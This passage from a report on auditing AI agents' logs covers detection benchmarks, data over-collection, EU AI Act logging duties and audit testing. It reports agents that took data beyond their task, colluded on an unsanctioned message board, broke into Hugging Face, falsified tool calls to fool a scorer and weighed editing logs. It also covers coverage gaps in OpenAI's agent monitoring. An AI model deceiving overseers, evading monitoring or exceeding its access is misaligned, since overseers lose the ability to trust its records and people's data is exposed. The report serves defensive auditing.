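| Starting rule, then model | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules, then model | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules cut token use by 69 percent, but the number of harmful runs caught fell from 66 to 59. Full review caught ten runs that the two-stage version missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser. The benchmark had recorded them by element number without the button text, so no rule could have detected what the agent clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the action but judged it too leniently.

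The detection rates depend partly on how refusals are counted. Anthropic's safeguards refused some audit requests because the runs contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 detections, 14 rested on a refusal alone. Without them, the two-stage rate falls to at least 55.6 percent and the full-review rate to at least 64.2 percent. One refusal disappeared when the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task instructing the agent to take screenshots. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible, but the human reviewer then receives a run with no explanation of what is wrong.

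The false alarm rate is uncertain as well. The two-stage version flagged 4 of only 68 harmless runs in the final test (5.9 percent), and 8 of another 33 that the researchers had used to check the revisions (24.2 percent). For a company with 1,000 harmless runs a week, that would be about 60 or about 240 false alarms. People have to read them all, so the difference may matter more to the company than the tokens the two-stage version saves.

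Zhang and colleagues also built two small multi-agent systems and attacked each ten times. The two-stage review caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms, using 82 percent fewer tokens than full review on one system and 86 percent fewer on the other. But the harmless runs included no legitimate sensitive operations, such as a planned deletion, so they were easy to tell apart from the attacks.

### Data the agent took but never disclosed

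Reviewers who read only an agent's answers will miss any data that it looked up without needing it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents for such lookups on 1,182 simulated tasks with no attacker, in 16 fields including healthcare, finance and law. The researchers decided beforehand which data each task required, made sure that an agent could finish with only that data, and then searched the tools' results for anything extra.

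In one task, an agent had to report two of a patient's blood test values. It could have requested only those two values from the database, but it asked for every field and also received the patient's national identity number and home address. Its answer contained only the two test values, so a reader would have found nothing wrong with it.

All ten agents in *PrivacyPeek* took unnecessary data, from 6.77 percent of cases for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 51.95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take more. In most cases where an agent took too much, its answer disclosed none of the extra data. The share of such cases, calculated from the paper's breakdown, ranges from 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 92 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

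An agent can later reveal the extra data it takes. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a pointed question about the sensitive item. In 45.60 percent of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 had taken out-of-scope data and then revealed a protected fact when questioned.

A log of arguments would have exposed the request for every field. In another case, an agent checked the status of Sarah Kim's loan application, and its search also returned a record about an unrelated applicant's immigration status. That record appeared only in the tool's result, so a company that wants to catch such cases has to log results, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. To avoid copying private data into the log, the company could record which fields and whose records came back, without the values.

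Somebody also has to write down what each task needs, or reviewers can't judge whether an agent accessed more than necessary. *PrivacyPeek* recommends that the workflow's owner do this with a privacy reviewer or another expert, rather than leaving it to the agent. This was easier in the benchmark, which used invented records and set a fixed boundary between necessary and extra access for every case. At a real company, people will disagree about whether an agent paying one invoice should read the supplier's older emails.

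Instructions alone didn't solve the problem for the agents tested. A prompt that listed the protected kinds of data lowered the rate from 48.22 to 36.47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.56 to 11.77 percent for GPT-5.1. These models are no longer current, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

### Finding the step that caused the problem

Suppose a reviewer confirms that 1,840 euros went to a thief instead of Norte Supplies. She starts with the payment record and traces the account number to the payee register, from which the payment agent had copied it correctly. The register's history shows that a second agent, which maintains supplier details, changed the number two days earlier after reading a forged email. The mistake to fix is therefore the second agent's, even though the payment agent made the harmful call.

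If the reviewer isn't sure whether a step caused the failure, she can rerun the task from that point in a test environment with the correct input. If the failure disappears, the step probably caused it. She should repeat the test several times, because the model may act differently on each run.

Models have done poorly at this kind of tracing. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs. In the original study, the best of three methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2 percent of cases. They also cite TRAIL, a collection of traces with errors marked by people. Models able to read very long texts did poorly at locating those errors. Both are early results from older models, so they provide a baseline for comparison but don't measure what current models can do.

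Errors spread when one agent passes its output to the next. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, they spread further in longer chains of agents, and when agents simply retried, they repeated the same mistake. The log may therefore contain many copies of an error, and the reviewer has to find the earliest. That is much easier if the records link each value to its source.

Identifying the right step may still not explain why the model behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should establish what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Ana's company couldn't conduct such an investigation, because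 only the developer has the training records, but it can correct the register, tighten its rules and report the case.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reviewer can read this reasoning along with the actions. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that monitors with access to the reasoning were better at detecting misbehaviour than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally more revealing.

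A payment record alone doesn't show why the agent paid a new account. If the agent's reasoning includes "the email says to use this account from now on", the reviewer knows to check that email next.

But the reasoning is text the model produced, and it may be incomplete or false. Zhang, Yang and Xu point out that a compromised agent may write misleading reasoning to hide its intentions. Training can also make reasoning less informative. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts without changing its actions. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid grading reasoning during training.

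An agent can also act against the good intentions in its reasoning. In *PrivacyPeek*, GPT-5.1 noted in its reasoning that data was labelled confidential and took it anyway.

According to Rein, current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. But he advises treating transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input. A reviewer can use incriminating reasoning as a lead and check it against the mediator's records. Innocent-looking reasoning should count for much less, because an agent hiding misbehaviour could write the same thing.

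### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of the agents worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the evidence. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

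The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of an unsanctioned message board that the agents had used, containing more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full reasoning. The investigators could work out which agents had asked for what, and why others had agreed, by matching messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

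| Finding | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated, although each was supposed to work alone | The message board and the transcripts | Some messages went through other channels |
| About 700 of them took part in the attack | The same records | Some may have joined only briefly |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | The agents' reasoning | AI analysts selected and summarised many of the passages |
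| About 7 percent of transcripts contained falsified tool calls | An automated search, which found 96 transcripts | The search missed some cases and may have missed subtle ones |

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so the team estimated that they had only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

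OpenAI's initial choice of transcripts also limited what the investigators could learn. It supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell from them how many agents had used the board without attacking anyone. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had joined the attack. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report over the later visits.

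The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. OpenAI could retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, which they used to check the method.

The most important finding for anyone who relies on a log is that agents falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while another had run. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the recorded actions could have believed a false entry, but the agent's plan to create it was visible in its reasoning. Some agents also considered editing the logs inside their own containers but correctly concluded that the authoritative record was elsewhere.

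The volume of material was another problem. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

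GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A company can reduce this risk by using another developer's model as a second analyst and having people check the passages that support the main conclusions.

Nobody could tell the investigators why a large group of agents stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and the origin of the behaviour in training. The investigators couldn't rule out that the later break-in gave agents the means to alter the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say it removed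 nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

Log review can find problems only in the runs it covers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, which found that some agent runs were not covered. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 99.2 percent of internal traffic from the coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75 to 94 percent of another kind of internal agent traffic was. According to *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (Collins, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

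### When the logs are missing

Sometimes investigators have only the text the agents produced. Suppose four agents at a company write a report on its suppliers, and somebody pastes it into an email. The report falsely states that Norte Supplies is bankrupt. The logs are gone, and nothing in the email shows which agent wrote that sentence.

Implicit execution tracing, a method that Nian and colleagues describe, can help an auditor work out which agent wrote each part of a report, if the company set it up beforehand. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. The method gives each agent a secret key and uses it to shift those choices slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the text and scores each part against every key. A new segment begins wherever the best-matching key changes, and each segment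 is assigned to the agent whose key matches it best.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' segments. That order isn't a full history of the run, because it doesn't show which agents exchanged messages.

Accuracy dropped sharply in a harder test, where the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. The method was then correct only 21.51 to 24.45 percent of the time, and the alternatives were correct 0 to 4.17 percent of the time. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be correct 17 to 25 percent of the time. The alternatives scored far below that, so the test may have required more than choosing between agents. Either way, investigators could use a method that is wrong about three times out of four to decide whom to investigate first, but not to support a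 finding of responsibility.

Nian and colleagues don't present the method as a substitute for logging. It can't check whether an agent followed a policy or repair records that somebody has altered. It would also help little with Ana's payments, which contain almost no text to analyse. If the company lost the payment log, it would have to reconstruct events from the bank statement, the mail server and the history of the payee register.

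## Meeting laws and standards on log keeping

A company that loses its agent's logs makes its own investigations harder, and in the European Union it may also break the law. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. Ana's payment agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but a similar agent would be if her company used it to rank job applicants.

### The logging duties in the AI Act

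Suppose Ana's company buys such a hiring agent from a software vendor. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the company is the deployer because it uses the system in its work.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires vendors to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.

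Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The hiring agent's vendor has to work out which events are relevant, much as Ana's company did with the fields its payment rules needed.

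Article 19, quoted in a record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), covers providers. They must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its own control, so if the hiring agent's log is on the vendor's servers, the vendor must keep it. Article 26 also requires deployers such as Ana's company to monitor the system, not just store its logs, and to suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

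None of these articles requires an agent to act only through mediated calls. The hiring agent could have a shell, and its own harness could write the log. If that log captured the relevant events, it could satisfy Article 12 even though nothing would stop the agent from deleting an applicant's file. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses either.

A mediator does not automatically satisfy Article 12 either. Suppose the hiring agent gradually starts ranking older applicants lower. Every call is permitted, and the mediator records each one correctly, but nobody can detect the change unless the log also contains the rankings and the data behind them.

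### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The product route applies when EU product law requires an outside assessment of a product, such as a medical device, and the AI is that product or a safety component of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed this route by amending the AI Act. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

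The other route covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives decisions on public benefits as another example.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's payment agent | No | Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers |
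| An agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is an Annex III use |
| An agent that decides claims for public benefits | Yes | Public benefits are an Annex III use |
| An agent that sets doses in an insulin pump | Yes | Its failure would endanger the patient |
| A coding agent sold only for software development | Usually not | Its stated purpose isn't in Annex III |
| A general office agent | Possibly | It depends on how the vendor describes it |

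Some systems with an Annex III use are exempt. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* gives as examples a system that performs a narrow procedural task and one that improves the result of work a person has completed. A system that profiles people is never exempt, according to the text of Article 6 quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

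The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft counts agents that work together as one system, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications and another score them. Only genuinely separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work could stay outside the rules.

General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify, because vendors often advertise them as able to do almost anything. The law firm Arthur Cox says a system isn't high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. But another firm, Hogan Lovells, warns that a system would count as high-risk if its documentation and marketing didn't consistently exclude those uses, and calls this a very significant expansion of the rules. A vendor that wants to avoid the logging duties would therefore need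 to explicitly exclude hiring, credit assessment and the other listed uses.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The regulation left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products whose own safety law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

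Systems already on the market get more lenient treatment. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Vendors often replace the model behind an agent, and if that counts as a significant change, they would have to meet the new duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

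### The European and international standards

Article 12 leaves most of the practical detail open, and standards bodies are still working on it. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

The draft standard for this purpose is prEN 18229-1, from the European standards body CEN. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline. The draft carries a warning that it may change and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

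Two of the draft's provisions would matter for agents. The first links how long a provider must keep logs to the kind of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until people can identify and attribute it. The six-month minimum could be too short, since an applicant might discover only after a year that a hiring agent had treated her unfairly. The second defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a log could have an entry for an approval that never came instead of a gap.

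The draft relies on another standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in AI systems generally. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft and says it contains common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, also lists the European version as a final draft. Companies can use both documents to plan, but should expect to adjust their logs when the final texts appear.

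### Delegation chains that cross companies

Each company keeps only the logs it controls, so the record of a task that passes through several companies is split among them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. She wants a refund but can't tell which agent made the mistake.

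| Who holds the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The traveller's app | "Book me a cheap flight" |
| The traveller's agent | A request to the agency for the cheapest economy seat |
| The booking agency | A request to the airline for any seat on the 9:00 flight |
| The airline | A business-class ticket with no cancellation |

Together, the four records show that the agency's agent dropped the word "economy". But the traveller has only the first two, and the airline has only the last and the request it received. One company's log of the delegation chain doesn't help if the mistake happened in another company's part of it.

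Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part and send information with each request, including an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, and the names of the agent and the person it acts for. An auditor can then collect every record with the same identifier and follow the references back to the traveller's request. Services would record each request as they received it, not as the agent reported it.

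The proposal has separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. If the traveller approves a higher price partway through a task, at 10:02, an auditor can use the permission record to establish whether the agent bought the ticket before or after the approval.

The design is for investigating events afterward, and Kühlewind and Birkholz don't cover using it to block actions. They acknowledge that it can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties conspire. The airline would need some reason to take part, such as a contract or a law.

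This work is at an early stage. Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted their proposal as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires within six months. The version of 7 September 2026 is an individual draft, meaning no IETF working group has adopted it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting to form a group on the subject, and the request was still listed as "Proposed" on 28 May. A group would still have to adopt a draft, agree on the text and get it through the IETF's review before it became a standard.

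*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, proposes a format for hash-chained records of agents' actions. Some of it would be useful to a developer, but it places the six-month retention rule in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also treats recording each period of use as a general duty, when Article 12 requires this only for remote biometric identification. That version expired on 29 September 2026. Because an individual draft can contain such errors, a vendor that advertises compliance with one hasn't shown that it complies with the AI Act.

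### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's secrets

A log detailed enough for an investigator can do serious harm if it leaks. Ana's agent reads her mailbox, so a full log of its results could contain a colleague's sick note, a password-reset link and every supplier's bank details. Data protection law still applies to personal data in the logs, because the AI Act doesn't override it. AESIA advises companies to keep records for an appropriate period and then delete them securely.

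A company can limit the exposure in several ways, and each takes something away from an investigator.

| Method | What an investigator can still do | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before the record is saved | Read whatever remains | The removed text is gone, even if somebody removed it by mistake |
| Keyed hashes, with the content in a restricted store | Check a document against the log | She needs permission, the key and an intact store |
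| Short retention | Read everything until the deadline | She can't investigate problems that surface later |
| Destroying an encryption key | See that a record existed, and when | She can never read its content |

**Redaction** works best for data that no investigator will need, such as passwords. The mediator can save its record before it adds the bank credential to a payment call, so the credential never enters the log. Redaction is riskier for emails. The reviewer who traced the stolen 1,840 euros to a forged email couldn't have confirmed that the thief's account number came from that email if software had removed every account number from the log.

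**Hashes** can replace a tool call's arguments in the log, as they do in halo-record. Sharif's format also hashes results, and requires companies that need the raw data to keep it in a separate system with access controls. But an ordinary hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. Anyone who knows the rest of a payment's arguments can find an amount between one cent and 10,000 euros by hashing all million possibilities, which a computer can do almost instantly. Sharif's format has this weakness because it uses ordinary hashes.

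A keyed hash prevents this, because nobody can test a guess without the secret key. Equal values still produce equal hashes, so an investigator can see that ten payments went to the same account before she gets permission to see the account number. Other readers of the log can see the same pattern, which may be sensitive. If the restricted store loses an email, the investigator can use the hash to check whether the supplier's copy matches the original, but she can't use it to recreate the text.

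Even a log of hashes shows that something happened at a certain time. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the identifier linking records across companies also lets someone follow a person's activity across services. They suggest that when a request leaves a company's systems, the company replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the mapping between the two private. An outside investigator would then need that company's cooperation to identify the people and agents behind the request.

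**Short retention** is the simplest method, but it can defeat the purpose of the log. If Ana's company deletes its records after six months, an accountant who checks last year's payments in January will find nothing from before July. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems to allow for audits and investigations. The company could also set different deadlines for different records, deleting the emails its agent read long before the payment records.

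**Destroying a key** lets a company erase one record's content without breaking the hash chain. The company encrypts each record's content with a separate key and computes the chain from the encrypted text. When it deletes a record's key and every backup of it, nobody can read the content, but the encrypted text stays the same, so the chain still passes verification.

Sharif's format replaces a deleted record with a marker, called a tombstone, that contains the original record's hash. The next record in the chain no longer matches the marker's content, so the verifier has to accept the hash stored in the marker. The verifier can't confirm that the marker gives the true time and reason for the deletion.

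Either kind of deletion could also be used to hide wrongdoing. A manager who wanted to hide a payment could destroy the key to its record and claim that someone had asked for their data to be erased. The company should require a second person's consent to destroy a key, and record who asked, who agreed and why.

A combination makes the most sense for Ana's company. The company can keep passwords out of the log and leave the payee, amount, invoice number and approval readable for as long as they might be needed for an audit or dispute. The emails can go into a restricted store, each with its own key and an earlier deletion date. If a supplier disputes a payment after that date, the investigator can still show which email the amount came from and that Ana approved it, but will have to ask the supplier for a copy of the email.

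## Testing whether a system meets the requirement

Suppose Ana's bank will accept payments from the agent only if an outside assessor confirms that every payment goes through the mediator and leaves a usable record. The company can show the assessor its design, its policies and last year's log, but a log with gaps can look complete. So the assessor has to make the system act and compare what it did with what it recorded.

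### The verdict an audit must deliver

The assessor wants to know whether a later audit could succeed, so she starts from what that audit has to produce. Nian and colleagues write its verdict in five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Part | Question | Possible answer for invoice 4821 |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | The agent paid Norte Supplies 1,840 euros |
| c, the context | In what circumstances? | The mediator had refused a request for 18,400 euros, and Ana had approved 1,840 |
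| ν, compliance | Did the action follow the policy? | Yes, under version 12 of the payment rules |
| r, responsibility | Who was responsible? | Ana, through the payment agent and send_payment |
| σ, integrity | How well protected is the evidence? | The mediator signed and hash-chained the records |

A system can lack any one of these and still have the other four. If anyone could have edited the log unnoticed, the other four answers are doubtful too.

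Nian and colleagues have tested mechanisms that support parts of this verdict, but they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Measuring the evidence

Nian and colleagues measure the first four parts with fractions. For integrity, they use the scale from unprotected to signed records described earlier.

| Measure | Fraction |
|---|---|
| Action coverage | Relevant actions with any record ÷ all relevant actions |
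| Record fidelity | Needed fields recorded ÷ all needed fields, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phases of the run visible in the log ÷ all phases that occurred |
| Decidable policies | Rules that the log can settle ÷ all rules |
| Completeness of attribution | Relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant actions |

Most of these fractions require a count of what really happened, which the log can't supply. That is the main reason to test with known actions.

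Some of the scores are easy to misread. A lifecycle coverage of 90 percent could mean that the log misses one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also count the missing steps or their duration. The share of decidable policies measures the log, not the agent's conduct, so if the log is enough to prove that the agent broke all ten of its rules, the score is 100 percent. One missing field can lower this score, as Proposition 1 implies. By convention, action coverage is also 100 percent when no relevant action took place, so an agent that did nothing during the test would get a perfect score. The assessor should report the counts along with the percentages.

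She also has to decide what score is good enough. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets a threshold on every measure, but they give no guidance on setting the thresholds. For payments, coverage below 100 percent is a failure, because the guarantee allows no exceptions.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish a short disclosure called an Auditability Card. It has one question for each part of the verdict and a sixth about missing logs. They filled in a partial card for Aegis, their group's mediator. The last column of the table below adds a way to check each answer.

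| Question | Answer for Aegis | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with name, arguments, output, time and decision | Cause an effect without an ordinary tool call |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation chains | Provoke a refusal, a retry and an approval |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call | Try to settle each rule from the log |
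| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session, and part of the chain behind them | Start a task that passes through two agents |
| What protects the records from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain | Alter a copy of the log |
| What happens if logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery, so an auditor needs outside evidence | Withhold some records and see what the auditor can still establish |

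The card makes it harder for a vendor to say only that its agent has "full audit logging". But the answers come from the developer, and the existence of a log is weak evidence that it contains what an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on 64 artificial cases, some with deliberately degraded evidence. Checking only whether a trace existed overstated what the evidence supported in 75 percent of cases, and checking for a ledger did so in 50 percent. A scorer that examined each property separately, such as who acted and under what authority, never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56 percent, so it isn't a substitute for an assessor.

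### Fixing the claim before reading the log

If the company can reinterpret its claim after seeing the results, it can explain away almost any gap. Zhao and colleagues therefore want four things settled beforehand: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

An assessor could restate "A person approves every payment" as "every payment the agent made from the company's account in November met version 12 of the payment rules". The records used to test this claim would be the mediator's log, the approval service's log and the bank statement. The assessor then lists the effects in scope and every known route to each, starting from the company's own inventory.

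The verdict can depend on which component wrote each record. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues approvals had no approval for it. The policy required the server's approval, so the email violated it. A single proven violation contradicts the claim that every email complied, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the assessor needs evidence that covers every email. If she has neither a proven violation nor such evidence, the verdict is "undecidable", and she should name the record that would have settled it.

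### Trying every route

The assessor now has the agent perform actions from a list she has written. For payments, she can use a test account and give each transfer a different amount, so that it is easy to find in every record. The list should include refused calls, retries, delegated tasks, scheduled payments and everything else in the inventory. A script can send some of the calls directly to the tools, since a model may decline to try an unusual route or choose a different one.

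She also needs to vary the requests within each route, because a system may log an action when the request is ordinary but miss it when the request is slightly different. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was trying to trigger audit records from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to test a new product. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that it had accessed the file. When he also asked it not to link to the file, the log didn't show the access.

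Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more narrowly, as an audit record that lacked the file's name. If so, action coverage would have been perfect but record fidelity poor. In a similar request reported on the site after Microsoft's fix, the file details appeared in the audit record. One successful request is weak evidence that every variation now works, and an assessor would want to repeat the whole set of requests after each major update.

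Next, she compares the mediator's log with records that neither the agent nor the mediator wrote, such as the bank's ledger or a cloud provider's log of file access. She checks each log entry against those records and each record against the log, and uses her own list of actions to explain any difference.

If the comparison matches records too loosely, it will report no gaps even when there are many. Dai and colleagues checked for this by comparing 199 unaltered records with the outside ledger from a different run. Their method correctly flagged all 199. The assessor can run the same check with a bank statement from another month.

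### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The assessor has the system make 200 payments by four routes, and the bank confirms all of them.

| Route | Known payments | Recorded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to send_payment | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Second attempt after a refusal | 44 | 44 | 100% |
| Task passed on by another agent | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Payment scheduled for a later date | 6 | 0 | 0% |
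| **All routes** | **200** | **194** | **97%** |

The log records every payment on three routes but none on the fourth, the scheduling tool, because a developer gave that tool its own login to the bank. The assessor scheduled only 3 percent of the test payments, so measured coverage is 97 percent, which could be mistaken for the loss of an occasional record. If the company scheduled 30 percent of its payments, real coverage would be 70 percent, and an agent could evade the log entirely by scheduling every payment. The assessor should report coverage for each route separately and fail the system because of the worst one.

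Record fidelity can hide a gap in the same way. Suppose each record needs five fields, and the 44 records of second attempts all lack the amount. The other 150 are complete, so fidelity is (150 × 5/5 + 44 × 4/5) ÷ 194, or about 95 percent. Yet nobody can use the log to check whether any of those 44 payments was for the right amount.

Suppose the company repairs both faults, and the assessor runs 300 new payments and finds all of them in the log. If the log misses each payment independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no gap is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01, so she can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1 percent. If the company makes 3,000 payments a year, a 1 percent miss rate could still leave about 30 of them unlogged.

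Even this modest conclusion holds only if the test resembles actual use. If all 300 payments were direct calls on a quiet afternoon, they are weak evidence about scheduled payments or about the end of the month, when the mediator is busy. If she divides them equally among six routes, each route gets 50, and the upper bound on its miss rate is no tighter than about 6 percent. She would need about 3,000 payments without a gap to lower the overall bound to 0.1 percent.

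Large numbers of payments help find intermittent faults, but a route that always bypasses the mediator shows up on the first attempt. An assessor with limited time should therefore try every route a few times before repeating any of them hundreds of times.

### Damaging the log and switching it off

To test the log's protection, the assessor works on a copy. She changes an amount, deletes a record, swaps two records and presents a second version of the history, then asks the company to run its normal checks. Her changes should include the last record, because the plain hash chain tested by Bindschaedler and colleagues failed to protect it. A harder test is to remove recent records, recompute the hashes and sign the shortened log with the company's key. This tests whether anyone checks the log against the accountant's copy of an earlier hash.

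She should also stop the mediator from writing one record. The company passes this part of the test only if its routine checks compare the log with the bank statement and find that the record is missing.

The tester then disables logging while the agent is working. She can fill the disk, disconnect the log server, make it respond too slowly or stop the recording program in the middle of a call. Each failure may trigger different code, so one successful test doesn't cover the others. An agent that makes payments may report that it has stopped, but the tester needs to check the bank account to see whether any money moved. No new payment should start after logging fails, and the log should mark any payment already under way as "outcome unknown".

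### Asking an outsider to reconstruct a run

Finally, the assessor gives the log and the policy to a reviewer who didn't see the run and asks for the five-part verdict. The reviewer gets no help from the company's engineers, because they may fill gaps in the log from memory. The assessor compares the reviewer's answers with what she knows happened and notes how long the reviewer took.

Good structure makes a log much faster to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check on a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of named fields returned only the right record. They chose the questions themselves, so an independent investigator might get worse results.

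A successful reconstruction shows that the log is readable, but the log may still be false. Dai and colleagues gave three AI models the records of coding runs. With the records, the models named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with at most 17 percent when they had only the final code. The models were much worse at noticing when someone had altered a record.

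| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
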